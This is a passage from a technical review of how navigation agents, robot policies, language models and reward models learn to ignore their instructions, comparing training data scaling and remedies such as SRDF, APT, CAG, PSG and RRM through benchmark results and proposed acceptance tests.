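They conclude that the number of buildings matters more than the number of paths. Quadrupling the buildings raised success by 1.4 points, while quadrupling the paths raised it by 0.3. But the extra paths helped SPL slightly more, raising it by 1.7 points compared with 1.4 for the extra buildings. Each of these figures has a sampling error of about 1 point, so the differences could be due to chance.

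Adding buildings to the training data may not help if they are poorly reconstructed. When the researchers used an earlier project's navigation maps, in which 29% of the connections passed through obstacles, 800 extra buildings brought no improvement. Adding 491 buildings with damaged images lowered success slightly, from 76.6% to 76.3%, but repairing the images raised it to 78.1%. Keeping generated routes from the new buildings in the final fine-tuning, as well as in pretraining, also raised success, from 76.6% to 79.1%.

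With a stronger image encoder and edited images, the agent reached 80% on R2R's final test.

### Better instructions for the same paths

More generated data cannot fully replace good instructions. An agent trained only on ScaleVLN's 4.9 million pairs succeeded in 63.9% of episodes in unseen buildings, while one trained only on R2R's 14,000 human instructions succeeded in 65.9%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel*, report this comparison as the motivation for their method, SRDF. It works in rounds:

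1. A generator writes instructions for a large pool of paths.
2. A navigation agent trains on them, then tries to follow each one.
3. Pairs in which the agent closely retraces the original path stay in the data.
4. The best pairs train a better generator, which rewrites the rejected instructions.

Success in unseen buildings rose from 78.6% to 82.4% in the first round, then to 83.6% and 84.4%. The first and largest gain came from replacing the old speaker with a fine-tuned multimodal language model, before the generator had received any filtered data.

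Another experiment holds the paths fixed and changes only the instructions.

| Instructions per path | Older generator | SRDF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.9% | 73.9% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| 6 | 72.8% | 76.9% |
| 12 | – | 77.1% |

With six instructions per path, the better text added 4.1 points, more than ScaleVLN gained by quadrupling either its buildings or its paths with the same agent design and image encoder. However, the sources of improvement are not independent, because SRDF's generator improved as its training data covered more buildings.

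The filter may keep bad pairs in the data, because if the agent can guess a path from the building's layout, it may retrace that path even when the instruction is wrong. Giving the agent instructions for other paths with the same starting point would show how often this happens.

The final agent succeeded in 86% of episodes in the unseen validation buildings and 85% of episodes in R2R's final test. People succeeded in 86% of the final test episodes, but their SPL was 76%, compared with the agent's 78%. The comparison somewhat favours the agent because it receives a full panorama at each step, while the people saw only what was in front of them.

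### Results from 2026

Newer systems do not necessarily score higher. *P3Nav* (2026), which trains perception, prediction and planning together, reports 76% on R2R's unseen validation buildings, 10 points below SRDF.

Much of the recent work uses R2R-CE, a harder version in which the agent moves freely instead of jumping between viewpoints. SRDF's agent reached 65% in R2R-CE's unseen validation buildings, using depth images and a module that proposes where to go next. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reached 57.5% with one model trained on both robot manipulation and navigation. AlphaNav, the agent in *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026), reached 53.3% with a 2-billion-parameter language model and a single forward-facing colour camera. It used no data beyond the standard navigation sets, but it practised on situations that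 its own mistakes led to. These scores can't be used to rank the training methods because the agents use different sensors.

### What a higher success rate leaves open

Adding data has generally raised success in unseen buildings more than targeted losses have. GOAT's causal modules added 2.5 points and GELA's word-level losses added 3.5. DUET, the agent design used in ScaleVLN and SRDF, rose from 72% to 86% with generated data and a larger image encoder.

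An agent that succeeds in 86% of unseen episodes almost certainly uses its instructions. Thomason and colleagues' agent without instructions succeeded only 13.3% of the time, although a control as strong as SRDF's agent would be more convincing. The success rate does not show which words the agent uses, or whether it would follow an unusual request in a building it knows well. When Sun and colleagues tested eight recent navigation models, hiding the named landmark did not reliably change most of the outputs more than hiding another region did.

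Path fidelity results provide some further evidence, since SRDF raised SDTW on R4R's indirect routes from the previous best of 34.0% to 44.6%. Measuring instruction sensitivity would still require a crossed test, in which researchers give the agent several instructions from the same starting view and record its first turn after each.

### Protecting what the vision-language model knows

Robot researchers can't generate correct demonstrations as easily as navigation researchers generate routes, so they have looked more closely at pretraining. A VLA such as π0 joins a pretrained vision-language model to an action expert, a smaller network that produces the movements and starts with random weights. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that training the two together made the policy worse at following language, presumably because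 the untrained expert's gradients disturb the vision-language model. In one example, π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of trash instead.

Freezing the vision-language model would preserve its knowledge, but the resulting policy had a success rate of 0%, because the model had never learned the features that robot control needs. Knowledge insulation, their solution, has three parts:

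- The vision-language model learns to predict actions as discrete tokens, alongside the action expert's continuous movements.
- It also continues to train on ordinary image and text data.
- The action expert reads the model's features, but its gradients do not flow back into the model.

A policy might not use the knowledge that its training preserves. π0.5 was trained with knowledge insulation, but in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* it usually went to the requested object's old location.

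### Pretraining the action expert

Xu and colleagues give the action expert useful weights before it sees any instructions. Their method, APT, starts from Bayes' rule:

π(a | v, l) ∝ π(a | v) × p(l | v, a)

The first factor describes which actions are plausible in the scene, and the second how well each one fits the instruction. Training has two main stages:

1. Train the action expert to predict actions from images alone, with the vision-language model frozen.
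2. Insert a new layer after each existing one, let the expert read the instruction, and train the whole expert on all the pretraining data. The vision-language model can train too.

The policy then trains on the target task as usual.

To fix a scene shortcut, APT first trains a policy that takes only the scene as input. The idea is that after stage 1, the expert has already learned what the scene can predict, so only the instruction can lower the loss much further. APT is still limited by the data, because if every demonstration in a scene shows the same task, stage 2 doesn't train the policy to use the instruction there.

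Xu and colleagues tested the parts of the method on a simulated pick-and-place task with random layouts and several objects in view.

| Training | Seen objects | Unseen objects | Unseen containers | Unseen objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, vision-language model trained too | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| One stage, gradients stopped | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Two stages, gradients stopped | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
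| Two stages, vision-language model trained too | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

Stopping the gradients did little by itself. This does not contradict Driess and colleagues, whose method also includes action tokens and image-text data. Two-stage training helped in every column, but the layers added in stage 2 may matter as much as the pretraining. When stage 1 trained all the layers and stage 2 added none, success on unseen objects was 56%, no better than with one-stage training.

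The same benchmark also measures language following separately from whether the robot completes the movement, which is rare. The ranges cover the two versions of APT in the previous table.

| Test | Followed the instruction, π0.5 | Followed the instruction, APT | Succeeded, π0.5 | Succeeded, APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen objects | 98% | 98% | 84% | 96–98% |
| Unseen objects | 82% | 88% | 70% | 74–84% |
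| Unseen containers | 94% | 96% | 86% | 90–92% |
| Unseen objects and surroundings | 62% | 82% | 50% | 58–62% |

With seen objects, APT's higher success rate came entirely from better execution, since both policies followed the instruction equally often. In the hardest test, language following improved by 20 points but success by at most 12. Success rates alone would have overstated the improvement in instruction following with seen objects and understated it in the hardest test.

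On LIBERO-PRO's Task test, the better version of APT averaged 28%, and it did about as well when objects swapped positions. Xu and colleagues report less than 1% for π0.5 on the Task test, but Chen and colleagues measured 21% after correcting the benchmark's delivery fault, so APT's real advantage over π0.5 may be much smaller than the first figure suggests.

On a real robot, APT completed 28 of 40 trials with unseen objects, containers and backgrounds, compared with 16 for π0.5. When one prompt combined two tasks, APT completed 13 of 20 trials and π0.5 none. Xu and colleagues traced all 20 of π0.5's failures to language errors, such as putting the second task's object in the first task's box. The two policies also differ in architecture, pretraining data and action format, so these trials do not isolate the effect of pretraining the action expert.

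### Where to spend the budget

New data should be judged by whether they add new combinations of scene and task. In the 300 demonstrations from three kitchens described earlier, the green kitchen has only the shelf task. A team with a budget for 100 more demonstrations could spend it in several ways.

| 100 extra demonstrations | Average information the instruction adds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 bits |
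| The same mixture as before | 0.31 bits |
| A fourth kitchen with only one task | 0.23 bits |
| The drawer task in the green kitchen | 0.73 bits |

More environments can therefore encourage the scene shortcut. A fourth kitchen could still help against the instruction shortcut if its drawer or stove is in a different place. Navigation largely avoids this trade-off because each new building comes with thousands of routes, many of which share a starting point. Robot datasets often have only one task per scene, which is one reason to be careful about applying navigation scaling results to them.

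The choice then depends on what the new data would add and how the current agent fails:

1. If the new data would put a second task in one-task scenes, or move the targets of familiar instructions, collect them before trying a new loss.
2. If they would repeat existing combinations, spend the money on new instructions with matching actions instead. Chen and colleagues found that quadrupling the original demonstrations did little for success when objects traded places.
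3. If the dataset already has varied combinations but the agent still fails a crossed test, try a targeted loss or two-stage pretraining. Both need those combinations to work with.
4. If the agent passes crossed tests in familiar scenes but fails in new buildings or with new objects, add environments, check the quality of generated instructions, and protect the vision-language model during training.

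## Testing whether a remedy has produced a new shortcut

A remedy can stop an agent from using one shortcut but leave it using another. Suppose a robot always did the drawer task in the red kitchen, whatever anyone asked. After retraining, it responds to a request for the stove by reaching for the place where the stove stood in the blue kitchen. The scene shortcut is gone, but the instruction shortcut is now visible. This could have happened in several ways.

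| What happened | Errors after the remedy | Check on the original agent |
|---|---|---|
| A new shortcut appeared | A kind of error that the agent did not make before | It does not make this error even when the old cue is missing |
| The remedy exposed an old shortcut | A second kind of error replaces the first in the same episodes | It makes the second kind of error when the old cue is missing |
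| One shortcut went and another stayed | One error rate falls and the other hardly changes | Both error rates were already high |

Shortcut substitution means that the remedy itself makes the agent rely more on another shortcut. This covers the first row and cases where an existing shortcut grows stronger.

The check on the original agent is necessary because one shortcut can hide another. If a robot always follows the scene, its behaviour doesn't show how it would respond to the words. Removing the usual target from the scene can reveal this. *When Vision Overrides Language* removed it, and the share of episodes in which three VLAs touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. If the original robot goes to where the requested object was during training once the usual target is gone, it already had the instruction shortcut.

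### An acceptance test

The test crosses a new request, moved objects, a new appearance and new wording. The request and the objects' positions determine where each shortcut would send the robot.

| Request | Objects | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut | Correct destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | In place | Target | Target | Target |
| New | In place | Old task's target | Requested object's training place | Requested object |
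| Familiar | Moved | Target's old place | Target's old place | Target's new place |
| New | Moved | Old task's place | Requested object's training place | Requested object's new place |

Each row needs four versions: unaltered, with a changed appearance, with a reworded instruction, and with both changes. That makes 16 conditions, one of which is the ordinary in-distribution test. Appearance and wording should not affect where the robot goes. The places in a row must be far enough apart to tell the destinations apart.

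1. Test the same model with and without the remedy, from the same starting states, and count the episodes gained and lost.
2. Record the first destination as well as success.
3. Decide beforehand how large a loss of in-distribution success is acceptable.
4. Repeat the training with at least three random seeds and report each run. In task scrubbing, π0.5's average concealed one run in which the shortcut survived almost intact.

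A success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points with 100 episodes per condition and about 2 points with 500.

Kondoh and colleagues ran nearly this test on CounterAlign, but they made each change separately. Their method improved success with new requests and moved objects, but success with changed appearances fell by 5 points. An average over the four changes would not have shown this drop.

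### Two routes from the instruction to the action

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* gives the clearest account of how a remedy can strengthen the wrong behaviour. In its masking experiment, π0.5 reached to moved targets 29 times in 200 episodes with neither route blocked. Blocking the image route cut this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. Blocking both left 4, so the reaches gained by blocking the direct route depended on the image route.

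In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked. Both routes led to the same target, so ordinary tests could not have revealed the conflict.

The researchers also gave the two routes different instructions. In one test, the image features carried a request for orange juice while the direct route carried a request for a second object. The robot went to the place where the second object had been during training in 16 of 50 episodes. It never went there when the direct route carried the orange juice request or no request. This is strong evidence that the direct route can carry the instruction shortcut, though the experiment covered only two tasks.

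### Amplifying the instruction

Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), from *When Vision Overrides Language*, tries to weaken the scene shortcut without changing the trained policy. Let m be the movement the policy predicts with the instruction and m₀ the movement it predicts without it. CAG uses

m₀ + ω(m − m₀)

where ω is 1.5 for π0.5. The difference m − m₀ estimates what the instruction contributes, and CAG makes that contribution 50% larger.

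However, the difference m − m₀ includes the effects of both routes. Let g be the effect of the image route and d the effect of the direct route. If the effects add up, m − m₀ = g + d, and CAG amplifies the pull towards a remembered place along with the pull towards the object.

Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), the method of *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, estimates g and d by blocking one route at a time, then uses

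m + 5g − d

Under the same assumption, this multiplies the image route's effect by six and removes the direct effect. PSG needs no training, but each decision takes about 0.25 seconds instead of 0.16.

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines guidance with training. Its method, Residual Semantic Steering (RSS), fine-tunes the policy on instructions reworded by a language model, then applies a formula of the same form as CAG's.

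### Results on new requests and moved targets

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested all of these, along with Xu and colleagues' APT, on LIBERO-PRO. The table gives target-reaching rates, the share of episodes in which the gripper first closed on the requested object. For tasks without a grasp, the first contact counts instead. The last row gives ordinary task success.

| Test | π0.5 | π0.5 with CAG | π0.5 with PSG | APT | RSS |
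|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New request, Object | 13.0% | 13.8% | 23.0% | 18.6% | 43.0% |
| New request, Goal | 65.4% | 65.0% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 64.0% |
| New request, Spatial | 55.4% | 64.2% | 56.6% | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| New request, average | 44.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% | 50.1% | 58.8% |
| Moved target, Object | 22.0% | 26.6% | 52.6% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| Moved target, Goal | 75.8% | 66.8% | 87.0% | 64.0% | 66.8% |
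| Moved target, Spatial | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Moved target, average | 62.6% | 61.1% | 76.5% | 54.9% | 78.7% |
| Standard LIBERO, success | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% | 96.1% | 96.6% |

Only the CAG and PSG columns are before-and-after tests, because both methods act on the same trained π0.5.

On average, CAG gained 3.1 points on new requests, nearly all on the Spatial suite, and lost 1.5 points on moved targets, on the Goal suite. Because the gain and the loss come from different suites, the averages don't establish that CAG traded one shortcut for another. Two Goal tasks account for the loss. Reaches to the wine bottle in the task of putting it on the rack fell from 100% to 32%, and contacts with the stove fell from 98% to 74%. The published results do not show where the robot went instead, so it is unclear whether these failures reflect the instruction shortcut.

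The alphabet soup is a clearer case. After the soup was moved, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 episodes without CAG but only 5 with it. Most of the first grasps landed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been during training. CAG had strengthened the instruction shortcut for the soup. It had the opposite effect for the orange juice, which π0.5 reached in 94% of episodes with CAG, up from 28%.

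PSG improved both averages, so a remedy can improve performance on new requests without reducing it on moved targets. On the moved Object tasks, PSG gained 153 of 500 episodes and lost none. With another noise seed for generating movements, it gained 147 and lost 3. The researchers chose PSG's two weights using tasks and starting states that overlap with the evaluation. In episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with that tuning, the reach rate still rose from 18.2% to 42.5%.

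PSG made some requests harder to follow. When asked for the bowl next to the ramekin, π0.5 reached it in 46% of episodes, PSG in 26% and CAG in 98%. PSG also depends on a working image route. On π0, which has a much weaker link between an object's name and its location, PSG produced only 6 reaches in 500 episodes with moved targets.

APT scored higher than π0.5 on new requests and lower on moved targets. Because the two are different models, these scores do not show whether pretraining APT's action expert replaced one shortcut with another. Testing that would require comparing APT's one-stage and two-stage versions on LIBERO-PRO, like the comparison Xu and colleagues ran on their pick-and-place task.

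Xu and colleagues found another apparent trade-off. LangForce beat π0.5 on new requests but did worse on moved targets, and they suggested that stronger reliance on language had suppressed useful visual cues. However, they compared two different models, and the same delivery fault in LIBERO-PRO may have lowered π0.5's score on new requests.

RSS had the highest average on both tests, which shows that one policy can do well on both, although it reached fewer moved targets than π0.5 on Goal. Because RSS is a separately trained model, its results do not show how much of the improvement comes from rewordings and how much from guidance.

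Zhan and colleagues' tests would not have settled whether a model with RSS follows instructions. They report that RSS raised π0.5's success with a blank instruction from 50% to 70%. They count this as robustness, but a stronger scene shortcut would produce the same result. On tests that requested something new, success after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning was 97% with RSS and 91% without, but after 100 steps it was 31% for both.

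### CAG on its own benchmark

*When Vision Overrides Language* evaluates two versions of CAG on LIBERO-CF. One obtains m₀ by removing the instruction from π0.5, and the other trains a separate vision-only policy to serve as m₀.

| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the request | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| CAG, instruction removed | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
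| CAG, separate vision-only policy | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

CAG clearly weakened the scene shortcut. But with the separate policy, completion of the old task fell by 24.7 points while completion of the new one rose by only 8.5. In many episodes, the robot stopped doing the wrong task without completing the right one. The benchmark does not record whether the robot went to the requested object's training place, so the instruction shortcut could have caused some of these failures.

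CAG helped OpenVLA-OFT much less. Even with the separate policy and a larger ω of 3, that model touched the requested object in only 11.3% of episodes, up from 4.7%. Like CofactVLA, CAG has little to amplify in such a policy. Increasing ω too far also made movements less accurate.

Another reason for caution is that a remedy can reduce success on in-distribution tasks. The real-robot trials in *When Vision Overrides Language* showed no loss on the original tasks, but *Seeing Is Not Reaching* measured a 9-point drop on standard LIBERO. The drop was largest on the Long suite, from 92.4% to 73.0%, and success on one of that suite's tasks fell from 70% to 8%.

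One attempted improvement, randomly removing instructions during fine-tuning, made π0.5's scene shortcut much stronger. This is a common way to prepare an image generator for this kind of guidance. On LIBERO-CF's Spatial suite, the fine-tuned policy touched the requested object in only 9.5% of episodes, compared with 39.3% for the original policy. It touched the old task's object in 89.3%, up from 61.3%. The training had given the policy more examples in which it had to choose actions from the scene alone.

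A few correct demonstrations can help as much as guidance (CAG). In a real-robot experiment with four under-represented tasks, π0.5 completed 8 of 40 trials without CAG and 20 with it after one demonstration of each task. After two demonstrations of each, it completed 22 without CAG and 30 with it.

### PerturBot: repairing one failure at a time

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, October 2026) tested three changes to π0.5's training data separately and in every combination. The robot had to put a named object in a named container.

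- Wrist-view perturbation (V) adds a distracting object to the wrist camera's image, away from the path of the grasp, so the recorded action stays correct.
- Caption enrichment (C) describes each movement in more detail, including the object's distinguishing features.
- Trajectory expansion (R) adds segments of random movements and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot actually did.

Two sets of 50 trials measured two failures, salience capture and motor inertia. In salience capture, the agent chooses a distractor near the wrist camera instead of the requested object. In motor inertia, it lifts the arm after the gripper has closed on nothing. Only salience capture involves a failure to follow the instruction, so these are not the same two shortcuts discussed in the rest of this reference.

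| Training data | Task success | Salience capture | Motor inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| V | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| C | 54% | 62% | 78% |
| R | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| V and C | 64% | 30% | 76% |
| V and R | 66% | 34% | 40% |
| C and R | 68% | 58% | 38% |
| V, C and R | 84% | 20% | 24% |

V mainly reduces salience capture, and R mainly reduces motor inertia. The other failure does not become more common in either case. With either remedy, the robot still has a problem it had before, which matches the third outcome in the opening table. Each failure rate has a margin of error of 11 to 14 points, so small increases could have gone unnoticed.

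C targets a different problem, in which a familiar noun triggers its usual action even when the verb changes. Liu and colleagues tested this in RoboTwin, for example by asking a robot to move a stapler in a scene where it usually pressed one. After ordinary fine-tuning, the robot performed the familiar action in 52% of trials. The full method reduced this to 19%, but only to 43% without C.

The controls support the choice of data. Doubling the ordinary demonstrations raised task success only to 48% and left salience capture at 66%. Adding captions of the same length but without the useful details gave 44% success, compared with 54% for C.

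Removing the wrist camera eliminated the distraction but also information the robot needed, so one failure rate is not enough to judge this remedy. Salience capture fell to 12%, the lowest rate of all, but overall success fell to 26%. The robot selected the requested object in 48% of trials, down from 88%, while the full method scored 90% on that test.

Liu and colleagues combine these two requirements in an offline score. For each kind of input, R measures how much the action changes when it should stay the same, and S measures how much of a required change the policy makes. With both limited to values between 0 and 1, the score is

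2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores the input has R = 0 and S = 0, so it scores 0 despite being perfectly stable. Across 36 trained models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding the targeted failures, compared with 0.31 for task success. The score can help select models for the full acceptance test, but it does not show whether a robot can finish the task.

### Precedents from vision research

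Research on images provides two controls that robot studies could use. *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examines visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. Such models often guess from the question alone. Two earlier methods had trained them to rely on image regions that people marked as relevant, and accuracy had improved on a test where the usual guesses were wrong.

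Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with irrelevant and random image regions and found similar gains. They concluded that the methods had kept the models from fitting language habits too closely but had not improved their use of the image. A simpler penalty that needed no region labels performed nearly as well as the best methods.

A higher score on a crossed test does not prove that a remedy worked for the intended reason. For example, comparing Ji and colleagues' object-marking loss with a version that marks random objects could help show whether the gain depends on marking the right ones. PerturBot's length-matched captions already serve as a similar control.

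Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested substitution more directly in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They built UrbanCars, an image dataset for classifying cars as urban or rural. In most training images, both the background and an additional object match the type of car. The test images vary these two cues independently. Several methods designed to suppress one known cue made models rely more on the other than ordinary training did, which is substitution in the sense used here. Ordinary training serves as the control that the comparison between APT and π0.5 lacks.

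There is little evidence that remedies create or strengthen shortcuts in language-conditioned agents. CAG strengthened a shortcut involving one object, the alphabet soup, but π0.5 already had that shortcut. Training on hard negatives taught some image-caption models to reject harmless rewordings, which is a better example of a new shortcut, but these models do not control robots. Most of the other cases are incomplete repairs or comparisons between different models. Researchers could test for new shortcuts with a robot version of UrbanCars in which each task has both a telltale background and a usual target position. They would apply a remedy to one cue and measure reliance on both over several training runs.

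## Applying the remedies to language models

Language models can neglect their instructions much as robots do. The model receives an input such as a passage or a multiple-choice question, where a robot would receive a camera view. If training nearly always paired that kind of input with one task, the model can do that task without using the instruction.

Reward models have a similar problem. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The reward model learns from examples in which people preferred one of two responses to a prompt. If the preferred response is usually longer or better formatted, the reward model can pick it without using the prompt.

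| | Robot | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Camera view | Passage or question, and its format | The two responses |
| Instruction | Request | Request | Prompt |
| Action | Movement | Response | Choice of response |
| Shortcut | Do the scene's usual task | Do the input's usual task | Choose the response that looks better in general |

The information bound applies here too, so the instruction can improve predictions only if the input leaves the task uncertain. For example, a user might give the problem "A box holds 4 pens. How many pens are in 3 boxes?" and ask for either the answer, 12, or twice the answer, 24. A model that gives 12 in both cases can do arithmetic but has ignored the second instruction.

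### From learning the format to following the request

Instruction tuning trains a language model on many tasks described in words, so that it can do new tasks from their descriptions. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) questioned whether the descriptions caused the gains. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on over 800 tasks. In one version, they replaced the definition of each classification task with a list of the permitted labels and deleted the definitions of other tasks. The model did almost as well on new tasks as one trained with full definitions.

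Much of the improvement came from learning the format. With one training example per task, the share of answers that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%. Accuracy rose from 13% to 43%, which is close to the 42.6% achieved by guessing at random among the permitted labels.

However, the prompts without definitions still contained two worked examples, from which the model could infer the task. The definitions were therefore largely redundant, but the model may still have been able to use them. Alpaca, a model trained on 52,000 varied instructions, depended more on the definitions. Removing them lowered its score on text-generation tasks from 44.4 to 34.8.

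More recent models show a similar pattern at small sizes. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave five Qwen3.5 models the same inputs with an ordinary instruction and an unusual one. The unusual instruction asked for a wrong option, the opposite sentiment or twice the correct number. Their failure rate is

P(usual answer under the unusual instruction | correct answer under the ordinary one)

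which leaves out questions the model could not answer in the first place.

| Model size (parameters) | Reading questions, wrong option | Financial news, opposite sentiment | Arithmetic, double the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 97.7% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 94.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 32.5% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 57.3% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 2.4% | 17.7% |

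The largest model mostly followed the unusual instructions, but it failed more often on arithmetic than the 9-billion-parameter model did. The reading questions had four options, so choosing at random would give a failure rate of 25%. The 9-billion-parameter model's 25.1% failure rate is therefore weak evidence that it understood the request.

These tests may underestimate what the models can do. Farajidizaji and Raina turned off the models' reasoning mode and took the answers to the reading and sentiment questions from the first token, so the models could not work out the correct answer and then avoid it.

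Reasoning does not always solve the problem, though. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) altered well-known puzzles and mathematics problems so that the familiar solution no longer worked. Reasoning models often overrode the stated conditions and solved the familiar version instead. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests eight kinds of instruction that go against training habits, such as writing code without comments.

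### Contrastive Instruction Tuning

*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (CoIN; Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies an InfoNCE loss to a language model's internal representation of an instruction, input and answer. A match is the same example with its instruction paraphrased. A hard negative keeps the instruction but changes the input and answer, for example from a sentence that calls for "yes" to one that calls for "no".

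| | Same request | Different request |
|---|---|---|
| Same input | Match (reworded) | Not used |
| Different input | Hard negative | Tried, but too easy |

Only the empty cell addresses the scene shortcut. Yan and colleagues found that examples from different tasks were already far apart, so contrasting them taught the model little. But their inputs also differed, which could have been enough to separate them. A batch of robot recordings from different kitchens has the same weakness.

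CoIN is closer to Chen and colleagues' method of keeping the instruction and changing the scene. It discourages the model from tying an instruction to one answer, but it doesn't train the model to respond differently to a familiar input.

Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples. They tested it on ten language tasks, using instructions with typing errors, replaced words, irrelevant text or new phrasing. Average accuracy was 2.5% higher than after ordinary training on the same data. This is evidence of robustness to wording, since the changes to the instructions didn't change the correct answers.

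Yan and colleagues describe a setting λ as the upper limit on the contrastive loss's weight, but their printed formula takes the maximum of λ and another value, which makes λ a lower limit. Anyone reimplementing their method should check how the loss is weighted.

### The same responses with a different prompt

Farajidizaji and Raina used their paired instructions only for testing. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, trained reward models on preference data with a comparable structure:

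1. Take a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response.
2. Copy the example and add a request for the shortest possible response if the rejected one is shorter, or for the longest possible response otherwise.
3. Reverse the preference in the copy.

The two responses now appear with two prompts that call for opposite choices, so the prompt supplies 1 bit of information about the preference. Mao and colleagues made such copies for a random half of their dataset. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher.

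| Training | Average accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Original pairs | 52.0% |
| With reversed copies | 46.4% |
| With reversed copies, prioritising some of the data | 51.6% |

The reversed copies lowered accuracy, and the reward model came to favour the responses that people had originally rejected. As with the new tasks in LangGap, correct labels for different instructions were not enough to make the training work.

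The experiment is weak evidence against paired prompts in general. All three averages are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the reward model had only a billion parameters. RewardBench also doesn't measure whether the model learned to follow the requests about length. Prioritising the data recovered most of the lost accuracy by favouring the original pairs, so the recovery doesn't show that the model used the prompt better. A more useful test would hold out some reversed pairs and measure how often the model's preference changes when it should.

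### Responses to other prompts as negatives

RRM, short for robust reward model, uses responses to other prompts as mismatched examples. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, combined each training example with two others chosen at random and labelled the new pairs by simple rules:

- A response written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt.
- Two responses written for other prompts are tied.

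Suppose people preferred a long answer about Rome with bold headings to a short one. If the prompt is changed to ask for a bread recipe, the two answers about Rome tie, and a plain recipe beats both. Length and headings then no longer reliably predict which answer wins.

The rules produce 14 new pairs for each original pair, many of them easy. Liu and colleagues scored half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This enlarged the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

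Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, using 70,000 original pairs and a different type of reward model. Both groups started from the same 9-billion-parameter language model.

| RewardBench category | Liu and colleagues, without → with RRM | Lu and colleagues, without → with RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% → 96.5% | 96.4% → 97.2% |
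| Hard chat | 51.5% → 65.6% | 63.4% → 68.0% |
| Safety | 78.5% → 83.9% | 89.7% → 81.0% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% → 90.6% | 82.9% → 91.4% |
| Average | 80.6% → 84.2% | 83.1% → 84.4% |

The average score and the score on hard chat questions improved in both comparisons, but safety and reasoning moved in opposite directions. The first rule may be unreliable for safety. If someone asks how to make a weapon and the rejected response explains how, an irrelevant bread recipe is arguably better. Liu and colleagues assume the rejected response is still acceptable because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt.

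RRM also improved language models trained with its scores. Their win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length, rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and their average response shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723. Without the tied pairs, the win rate still reached 51.7%, so most of the gain came from the first rule. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), by a different group, also found RRM's negatives effective.

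However, a reward model can apply both rules by checking only the topic, without distinguishing a summary of an article from a list of the article's errors. Harder negatives could come from other requests about the same article, just as robot researchers draw negatives from the same scene.

### Separating what the prompt contributes

Mao and colleagues found that the difference between two responses' scores hardly changed, on average, when they replaced the prompt with a random one. They use the term "prompt-free gap" for the part of this difference that depends only on the responses.

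Let Δ(x) be the first response's score minus the second's when the prompt is x. The prompt-free gap, G, is the number for which

E[σ(Δ(x) − G)] = 1/2

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in scores into a probability of preferring the first response. The average covers prompts that could have led to these responses. Once G is subtracted, the reward model has no overall preference between the two. With two equally likely prompts, the calculation gives results like these.

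| Gap with prompt 1 | Gap with prompt 2 | Prompt-free gap | Contribution of prompt 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

During training, the method updates the model on the examples in each batch with small prompt-free gaps and puts those with large gaps back for later. In a dataset where 80% of the preferred responses were longer, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%, probably because it gave more weight to the exceptions.

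On ordinary preference data, the method also outperformed RRM.

| Starting model | Ordinary training | RRM | Prioritised by prompt-free gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 66% | 70% | 75% |

If only one prompt could plausibly have led to the two responses, the method's average covers only that prompt, so the whole gap counts as prompt-free. This limit resembles that of a robot dataset with one task per scene.

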